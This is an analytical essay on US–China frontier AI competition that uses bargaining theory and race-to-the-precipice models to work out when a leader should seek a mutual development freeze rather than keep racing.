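# Whether the US lead in AI is growing or shrinking, and what that means for American interest in a freeze

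## What a freeze is and what it means to lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China lead the world in building them, with American companies ahead. Analysts measure the American lead in different ways and disagree about whether it will grow or shrink. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and company executives have proposed slowing or pausing this work because they fear that people will misuse very capable systems or lose control of them. For the United States, these proposals also raise the strategic question of whether stopping would give up its lead or protect it.

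On one view, a leader that expects its lead to grow should keep racing, because each further year of competition leaves it better placed. If it expects the lead to shrink, it should seek a freeze early, while it still has a lead to keep.

### How a freeze became a practical question

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but the companies did not pause.

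The Future of Life Institute made a new demand in October 2025, this time with no end date. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that Steve Bannon had signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former national security adviser among the signatories. The Institute has since counted more than 71,000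 signatures.

The Statement does not say which countries would have to stop or how anyone would check, and critics attacked that omission. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf (2026) recorded favourable responses from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

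### Freezes, slowdowns and unilateral halts

A freeze is a verified agreement under which countries stop making more capable frontier models for a set time or until they meet some condition. In a slowdown, which many people now call pacing, development continues at a deliberately reduced speed. Amodei wants only a slowdown, and writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Others use the word more loosely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls it vague and thinks it could cover many different policies. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry still has to settle whether "paced" refers to what models can do or to how companies divide their computing power.

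The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, shows how a slowdown can become a pause. The group suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves about 5 percent for building stronger models. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would turn the slowdown into a pause. The group admits that even this pause would not stop all progress. Companies could stockpile training data for use after it ends, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

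In a freeze in this sense, both countries stop, and if both comply, the gap between their best models stays roughly the same. In a unilateral halt, one country stops while its rival keeps advancing. The American Enterprise Institute's warning is a good objection to a unilateral halt, but a much weaker one to a mutual freeze, where the main worry is cheating.

### What would stop and what would go on

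*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for a freeze. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe from superintelligence built with present methods. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nobody in a member country could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

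A cap on training would not by itself stop AI abilities from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while exempting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

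Chip factories would stay open under monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to move the hardware into an inspected facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the factories and hardware is a real concession, because a country that broke the agreement with its data centres intact might advance quickly, whereas one that first had to rebuild the whole chip industry might need a decade or more. They accept this risk to keep existing models in service.

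Safety research would continue under most proposals. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling it apart from work that makes models stronger, since most projects will probably do some of both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the results, because a company gains little from an improvement it has to share with its competitors.

Proposals also differ in how long a freeze would last. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant safety problems, which could take decades. Semafor describes the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), the two countries in that scenario reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with models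 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

A freeze could give up the leader's advantage or preserve it. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their treaty that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Gan models a pause in which each side stays where it is, so the gap between them does not change. The case for freezing early needs something close to Gan's version, because a leader has no reason to hurry into an agreement that gives up its lead.

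### Compute, export controls and diffusion

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Companies can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Compute is also the easiest part of AI for governments to control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. American export controls take advantage of this concentration to limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In a 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and said democracies were well ahead in it. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese developers.

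A follower can also advance through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results. This can happen through published research, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### Three measures of a lead

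Suppose the leader's best model scores 112 on an ability scale, the follower's best scores 100, and both gain 2 points a month. The capability gap is the current difference, 12 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current ability. The leader took six months to gain those 12 points, so the lag is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 112 if the leader stopped today.

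The answer would again be six months if the follower made all its progress through its own research. Suppose instead that its own research yields only 0.4 points a month and diffusion supplies the other 1.6. Once the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy, and the follower has less left to copy as it closes in. In Gan's simplest model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, which here is two-fifteenths, or about 13 percent.

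| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap (points) | Follower's monthly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Gan's general formula is T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a), where T is the catch-up time, G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's own monthly progress, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With these numbers, T is about 12 months, twice the lag.

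The points are invented, but the proportions are close to Gan's. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, and calculates how much copying that implies. Copying would have to supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress if the lag were six months, 94 percent if it were four, and 58 percent if it were eight. Nobody has measured the true share. In a fuller version of the model, where compute keeps growing, a follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing would catch up in 4.4 months.

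This affects how to read estimates of how long the US could halt before losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after a unilateral American halt, which in effect assumes that catching up would take as long as the current lag. Gan's reasoning would double that figure, but only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American work. If they mostly do their own research, six months is more accurate.

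### The size of a lead and its trend

Two descriptions of the American lead published on 16 April 2026 seem to contradict each other, but both could be right. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported the findings of a Stanford study for Fortune. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a House committee hearing, wrote that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind and that the US had a clear lead across a wide range of tests. "Nearly erased" describes the lead relative to its former size, while Chan was describing its size that spring.

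The argument about racing and freezing depends on how a leader expects its lead to change, rather than on how it has changed so far. For example, two leaders might each be six months ahead today. The first was three months ahead a year ago and expects to be nine months ahead next year. The second was twelve months ahead a year ago and expects to be three months ahead next year. According to the argument, the first should race and the second should freeze.

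A leader also has some influence over its own trend. Export controls slow the follower's own research, and better security against theft and distillation slows diffusion. Gan calculates that with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. A slowdown by the leader has the opposite effect. If the leader in the example above dropped to 1 point a month, the gap would shrink from 12 points towards 4.5, and the catch-up time would fall with it. The follower would still never overtake the leader, because the follower's own research yields only 0.4 points a month.

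A lead can even shrink in months while growing in points. Suppose the follower cuts its lag from six months to four while progress on both sides speeds up from 2 points a month to 4. The gap then grows from 12 points to 16. An analyst who counts months would see a reason to freeze, while one who counts points would see a reason to race. The more progress accelerates, the more the two measures can diverge. In Gan's scenario, where AI does more and more of the work of AI research, the leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of his capability scale and only three to cover the second. A follower three months behind at the end would be half the scale behind.

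## Comparing a freeze with racing when the lead is expected to grow or shrink

The advice to race while a lead grows and freeze before it shrinks rests on an older theory about how countries behave when power is shifting between them. The two most relevant papers, by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, are about war and don't mention AI, so the theory needs some adapting before it applies to a freeze.

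### Why a declining country prefers to settle early

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries fight when fighting harms both. Suppose two countries are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each $20. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than $30. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a deal. They may know things about their own strength that they have reasons to hide or exaggerate. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer the deal but one will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

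Shifting power creates a commitment problem because the rising country cannot bind itself to keep a deal once it is stronger. Suppose the rising country has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and a 70 percent chance from next year on, and that a war destroys 20 percent of whatever the two are fighting over. If the declining country fights now, it can expect 48 percent of the total (0.6 × 0.8), and the rising country can expect 32 percent. Both would prefer a permanent even split. Next year, however, the rising country could expect 56 percent from a war, so it would demand at least that much and leave the declining country with at most 44 percent. The declining country therefore fights now. Even very generous concessions in the first year cannot make up for its later losses if both countries care enough about later years.

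Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. In his version of the model, patient countries go to war if D × (1 − d) > d, where D is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. In the example, D is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.24 and the countries go to war. If D were only 0.2, the left side would be 0.16, and the two could stay at peace by adjusting their terms. Powell finds that in several kinds of conflict, bargaining fails when a single shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

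In Fearon's account, the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack. It can fear this while trusting its rival's motives, because even a well-meaning government will ask for more when it can get more. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it grew stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it was the only cause.

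Fearon points out that a rising country may gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, since its rival then has less reason to attack. European powers used to do this through a practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains.

### Which country is declining in AI

If the American lead is shrinking, the United States is the declining country and China is the rising one. A Chinese promise to respect American interests after catching up would be as weak as a Russian promise about the Balkans. A freeze would do more than a promise because it would stop the shift in power.

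If the lead is growing, American promises become the hard ones to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once AI has made the United States far richer and stronger. Another, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Public promises would help less than usual, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to benefit.

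Patell and Guest worry that a rival in this position might attack to stop the United States from getting such systems. They think the rival would be easier to reassure if it doubted that AI could bring that kind of dominance, or expected the dominance to be temporary. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two reasons for war to the same situation and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before one country develops superintelligence. A leader whose lead is growing therefore has to count the risk of war as a reason against racing.

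### A two-outcome calculation

A simple calculation puts the trend and the danger together. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose AI development ends either in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, or in survival, in which case the two divide all future influence over the world economy and international politics. The leader has a share p0 of that influence under a freeze and expects a share p1 after a race. The risk of catastrophe is q under a freeze and r in a race. Freezing is better for the leader if

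p0 × (1 − q) > p1 × (1 − r).

Let p0 be 0.6, q be 0.05 and r be 0.20. A freeze is then worth 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57.

| Leader's expected share after a race | Value of racing | Value of freezing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | Freeze |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | Freeze |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 | Freeze |
| 0.7125 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Either |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Race |

Racing breaks even with freezing if the leader's share grows to 0.7125. A leader that expects its share to grow from 0.60 to 0.70 should still freeze, because the gain is too small to outweigh the extra danger. The rule that a growing leader should race and a shrinking one should freeze is exactly right only when racing is no more dangerous than freezing, which makes the break-even share 0.60.

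People who disagree about the danger will get very different break-even shares. In their model of an AI race, Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. With those risks, the break-even share is about 0.71. In one of Gan's scenarios, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed and 27 percent if both first pause for 12 months and continue safety research. A leader that believed those numbers should freeze even if racing would give it all future influence. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate, and treats a risk that high as the top of a range. A growing American lead could also change the risk itself. If it added five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by making a major war more likely, r in the original example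 would be 0.25 and the break-even share would rise to 0.76.

The calculation also assumes that a government cares only about its share. Gan's model gives survival some value regardless of who is in control. If survival is worth a quarter as much as complete control, as in his example, the break-even share in the table rises from 0.71 to 0.76.

### Whether the follower would agree

A freeze also needs the follower's consent. In the same example, the follower has 0.40 of future influence under a freeze, worth 0.38 after allowing for the risk. Its break-even share is 0.475 (0.38 ÷ 0.80), so it should accept a freeze unless it expects a larger share from a race.

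Suppose both countries have the same forecast. If freezing and racing are equally risky, one country will refuse a freeze unless they expect no change, because any share one gains, the other loses. If they expect no change, both are indifferent. The extra risk of racing makes a deal possible, much as the cost of fighting does in Fearon's model. With the numbers above, both countries prefer a freeze if they expect the leader to end up with a share between 0.525 and 0.7125. Above that range the leader refuses, and below it the follower does.

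The lower limit complicates the advice to freeze when a lead is shrinking. For a leader that expects to fall to 0.45, a freeze is worth 0.57 and racing 0.36. But the follower then expects 0.55, so racing is worth 0.44 to it and a freeze only 0.38. The faster a lead is shrinking, the more the leader gains from a freeze and the less reason the follower has to agree to one. If the follower refuses, the leader can only race or halt alone.

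The two countries may also have different forecasts, and both may expect to gain. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is sure it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. With AI, the extra danger of racing means that both countries can be somewhat too optimistic and still prefer a freeze. Their break-even shares add up to 1.1875, so the shares they expect can total up to 0.1875 more than there is to divide, as long as neither country expects more than its own break-even share. For example, a leader expecting 0.68 and a follower expecting 0.45 should both freeze. If they expect 0.72 and 0.50, both race, although at least one of them must be wrong.

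Both sides show signs of this kind of optimism. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, put the US lead at eight months. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that tighter export controls could widen it to 18 or 24 months, and that China believes it can catch up. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute American talk of a slowdown to anxiety as China closes the gap. These statements don't show what shares the two governments expect, but they do suggest that each could find someone at home to tell it that its position will improve with time.

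Fearon explains why rival governments often fail to agree on one forecast, even though they could in principle compare what they know. A government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, so its rival discounts what it hears. A government may also have to hide its real strengths to keep them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders understood the quality of their army much better than the Russians did, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A country with a strong unreleased model or a new training method would face the same choice between revealing its advantage and keeping it.

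### Changing the terms to get agreement

When one country would refuse a freeze at the present shares, a freeze at different shares may still suit both. If the leader expects to fall to 0.45, both countries do better than in a race under any freeze that leaves the leader with a share between about 0.38 and 0.54. The leader has 0.60 now, so it would have to give up at least 0.06 to get the follower's agreement. This resembles the old practice of compensation, except that here the declining country provides the compensation.

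Some proposals for a deal with China include concessions like this. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let companies in several countries reach comparable levels of ability, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan. A leader that wants a freeze mainly to stay ahead would give up part of what it wants by making these concessions.

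Pressure could have the same effect as a concession by making a race less attractive to the follower. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to encourage a mutual deal with a threat, which they call throttling. In the example, anything that cut the follower's expected share from 0.55 to below 0.475 would be enough. McGuire's export controls would also lower the follower's expected share, but if they raised the leader's above 0.7125, the leader would lose interest in a freeze.

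Powell describes how a concession can weaken a country in later bargaining, because some of the things countries bargain over, such as strategic territory, are themselves sources of power. Advanced chips are also a source of power. If the United States sold China large numbers of them in return for a freeze and the freeze then collapsed, China would start the new race with more compute.

### Freezing now or later

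So far the comparison has been between freezing now and racing to the end, but the leader could also race for a while and freeze later. McGuire recommends something similar, though not a freeze. He would first use export controls to widen the lead, to create the conditions for a later agreement on AI safety. Suppose the leader expects its share to rise to 0.70, and that racing until then carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. A freeze at that point, with the usual 5 percent risk, is worth 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.63. That is better than the 0.57 from freezing now, even though freezing now is better than racing to the end for the same share. If the risk in the meantime is more than about 14 percent, waiting is worse than freezing now. If the leader's share would instead fall to 0.55, waiting is worth only 0.50, and the leader should try to freeze now.

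McGuire thinks China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. He argues that if China saw a wide and growing gap, it would consider even modest limits on American AI worth having, and would keep its side of a deal for fear of American reprisals. This is a reasonable account of why China might comply, but it does not explain why China should expect the United States to comply. The United States would by then be much stronger than China, and Patell and Guest think a much stronger country has difficulty making its promises believable.

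China Books Review's *Before parity* (2026) makes the opposite forecast, calling the American advantage "likely temporary", and recommends using the time before China catches up to shape the rules of competition. But it also warns that, if AI follows the history of nuclear weapons, serious talks on controlling it will have to wait until China has comparable abilities. That would be bad for the United States if its lead is shrinking, because China would be ready to negotiate only once there was no lead left to preserve. An article in Lawfare argues that both countries should race less even when they are level. The calculation partly supports this, since if each country holds 0.50, each should prefer a freeze unless it expects a race to give it more than about 0.59.

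### How the answer changes if the assumptions fail

All of this assumes that a freeze would keep each country's share fixed, but cheating or theft could reduce the leader's share. A leader that expects to keep 0.60 in a race should still freeze as long as the freeze leaves it with at least 0.505, a loss of almost a tenth of total influence. The acceptable loss is smaller for a leader that expects a race to improve its position. The leader's share could also rise during a freeze. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) writes that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. A freeze that stopped new models but left existing ones in use might therefore favour the United States, which would make it more attractive to Washington and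 less attractive to Beijing.

Parrack calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal the models. This affects what a government would expect from a race. It might expect its influence to decline if it considers only how many months Chinese models trail American ones, but it might expect its position to improve if it looks at compute.

Uncertainty about the forecast doesn't by itself change the leader's best choice. A leader that thinks 0.45 and 0.85 are equally likely has an average expected share of 0.65, and in this calculation it should choose as if it were sure of 0.65. A wrong forecast can still lead to a loss, and the size depends on the mistake. The leader loses 0.07 if it freezes because it expects 0.70 from a race that would have brought 0.80, but it loses 0.17 if it races because it expects 0.80 and ends up with 0.50. Waiting for better evidence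 is also risky, because evidence that convinces the leader it is falling behind will probably convince the follower too, and the follower may then no longer want a freeze.

The benefits that people would miss during a freeze could be a bigger problem. Better AI might cure diseases or make countries richer, and a freeze would delay these gains, if not lose them for good. If a freeze reduced the value of the future by more than about 16 percent, it would cancel out the safety advantage in the example, and a leader expecting no change in its share should race. A freeze that lost 2 percent of the remaining value each year would reach that point in its ninth year. Powell similarly argues that a country may prefer to fight if deterrence means paying for a large army indefinitely. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might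 drive the United States to war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to enjoy the growth it brings. That is a good argument for a delay that makes catastrophe much less likely, but it weakens as the delay gets longer and the reduction in risk gets smaller.

How the freeze ends may matter most. If it is temporary, and the two countries then race to the same shares they would have reached without it, the leader's expected share is the same whether or not it freezes, so its choice depends on the risk and not on the trend. A leader that expects its share to grow to 0.80 would get 0.76 from a temporary freeze and 0.64 from racing at once, although it should reject a permanent freeze. The follower would also gain, from 0.16 to 0.19. A leader that expects to fall to 0.45 would still be safer with a temporary freeze,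 but would only postpone its decline. So a declining leader should want a long freeze, while a growing leader, or a follower that expects to catch up, should want a short one.

A temporary freeze is worth having for safety only if it makes the race that follows less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent if the danger ends once the first country reaches the most advanced systems. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it reaches those systems too, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

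Some proposals, such as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, give a condition for ending the freeze instead of a date, and the two governments could easily disagree about whether it had been met. A country that expected to gain from a new race would have a reason to declare the condition met. Under Plan A, if the agreement broke down, the compute each country had built since signing it would be destroyed, in some cases by switches its rival controlled. A country that broke the agreement would then lose much of the strength it had gained since signing it.

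## Adding the size of the lead and the risk of losing control

The calculations so far used a fixed number for the danger of a race. In practice, the danger depends on how much each country neglects safety to get ahead, which depends partly on how close the two are. A country with a large lead can be careful and still stay ahead, while two countries that are almost level have the most to gain from hurrying. Under the trend argument, a growing lead is a reason to race, but if the lead is also large, its size can be a reason to slow down, because the country loses the least by doing so.

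### Why close rivals cut the most corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers build on. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

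If the teams know each other's ability, a follower that is Δ behind a leader with safety level s has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the follower and losing is worth (1 − e) × s, so the follower has no reason to try if s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster under full enmity (e = 1) and a 40 percent risk when e is 0.5. If the two best teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

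### Adding the choice to pause

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with two policies. A country that races runs their 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses is safe but loses ground to a rival that races. Four quantities decide what each country should do:

- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is zero when the countries are level.
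- W is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which falls on both countries. When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C at 0.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas one country always wins, so σ really measures how much luck decides which.

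When both countries choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing while its rival pauses helps a country as much as adding 0.15 to its ability. A lead of 0.2 is a third larger than that, so if cutting corners would gain the follower three months, a lead of 0.2 is like a lead of four months.

If the follower pauses, the leader should pause as well when

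C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1, with B = (1 − s)/σ.

Here s = 0.85 is the safety level of a country that races, and P(lose) is the leader's chance of losing when both countries choose the same policy. The follower's condition is the same, but uses the follower's chance of losing.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.2, B is 0.75 and the coefficient on P(lose) is 3.52. At parity, each country has a 50 percent chance of losing, so each will match a pause only if C is at least 3.52 × 0.5 − 1, or 0.76. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of losing is 27 percent and its threshold falls just below zero, so it will match a pause even if a catastrophe is no worse than defeat. The follower's chance of losing is 73 percent, and its threshold is 1.57.

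A country must fear catastrophe more to pause while its rival races. The condition becomes C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1. At parity, C must be at least 2.16 for both countries. With a lead of 0.2, the minimum is 0.70 for the leader and 3.63 for the follower.

These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. In Preemption both countries race. In Trust each country pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony both pause. The table gives the values of C that lead to each situation, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

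| Lead (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | none | above 2.16 |
| 0.1 | below 1.19 | 1.19 to 1.39 | none | above 1.39 |
| 0.2 | below 0.70 | none | 0.70 to 1.57 | above 1.57 |
| 0.4 | none | none | below 2.10 | above 2.10 |

### The follower as the obstacle

The table partly supports the idea that a large lead makes the world safer. If C is 1, countries at parity may end up racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that is 0.2 ahead does better by pausing, even while the follower races. Its chance of winning drops from 73 to 56 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls to 6.6 percent, because a catastrophe can now happen only if the follower wins. With a lead of 0.4, the risk is 3.3 percent.

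But a mutual pause becomes harder to reach as the lead grows. The follower's threshold rises from 0.76 at parity to 1.57 and then 2.10. A country that is far behind will probably lose a careful race, so it gives up little by gambling. At C = 1, the follower will keep to a mutual pause only if the lead is smaller than about 0.055.

A small lead can also be worse than none. With a lead of 0.1, the countries are certain to race if C is below 1.19, whereas at parity a mutual pause is possible once C reaches 0.76. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found something similar in a model where the follower can catch up over time. If the two countries are bitter rivals and the follower is only a little behind, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are less hostile or the follower is far behind, it holds back, and catching up makes the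 race more dangerous. The experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the risk comes from the trailing side.

### How much the thresholds depend on the assumptions

Setting W at 1 treats defeat as total, but the first country to build superintelligence might not win that much. If W is 0.7, the threshold for a mutual pause falls from 0.76 to 0.23 at parity, and the follower's threshold at a lead of 0.2 falls from 1.57 to 0.80. Less luck raises both thresholds, to 1.59 and 3.56 when σ is 0.1, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide the race.

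In the surveys behind the 15 percent figure, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), which models competing companies, uses risks of 25 and 75 percent for development at full speed. At 25 percent, the threshold for a mutual pause would be 0.43 at parity, and 1.09 for a follower that is 0.2 behind. At 75 percent, both countries would keep to a mutual pause at any non-negative C, even if one led by 0.2. But they would be more afraid of pausing alone, because in this model a country that takes more risk also moves faster. At parity, the threshold for pausing while the rival races would rise from 2.16 to 5.9.

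Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Concern is clearly growing, but people may worry more because they think a catastrophe is more likely, which in the model would change the 15 percent and not C. Polls and declarations also don't show what Washington or Beijing would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban the paper defends.

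A pause in this model also differs from a freeze because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. A leader that is 0.2 ahead has a 73 percent chance of being that country. Nobody would win while a freeze lasted, so the leader might like a freeze less than a careful race it expected to win, and the follower might like it more.

### What a single choice leaves out

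Each country in the model chooses only once, so the model accounts for the size of a lead but not for whether it is growing or shrinking. Countries also cannot race now and pause later, catch up during a pause, or retaliate against a rival that breaks one.

Comparing the model's results for different leads gives a rough idea of how a trend would matter. Suppose C is 1 and the lead is shrinking from 0.2 to 0.05. At 0.2, the follower refuses to pause, and the leader's best choice is to pause alone, which is worth 0.50 to it. At 0.05, the follower would keep to a mutual pause, which is worth 0.56 to the leader if each trusts the other. So the leader does better by waiting if the risk of catastrophe in the meantime is below about 4 percent. In this example, the follower becomes willing to pause only when most of the lead is gone, unless the leader offers it something more. That makes it harder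 for the leader to settle while its lead is large, as it should according to the trend argument.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than full-speed development. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology is more advanced than anyone knows how to make safe. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, so both do better this way if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above roughly 10 percent.

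In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is high enough for pacing to work, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout, so the leader doesn't need its consent, but the pause can last only as long as the lead does. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. In between, both racing and pacing are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

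### Whether it helps to know the size of the gap

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing the teams' abilities can increase the risk of disaster. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to take chances. For two teams with full enmity, whose abilities vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

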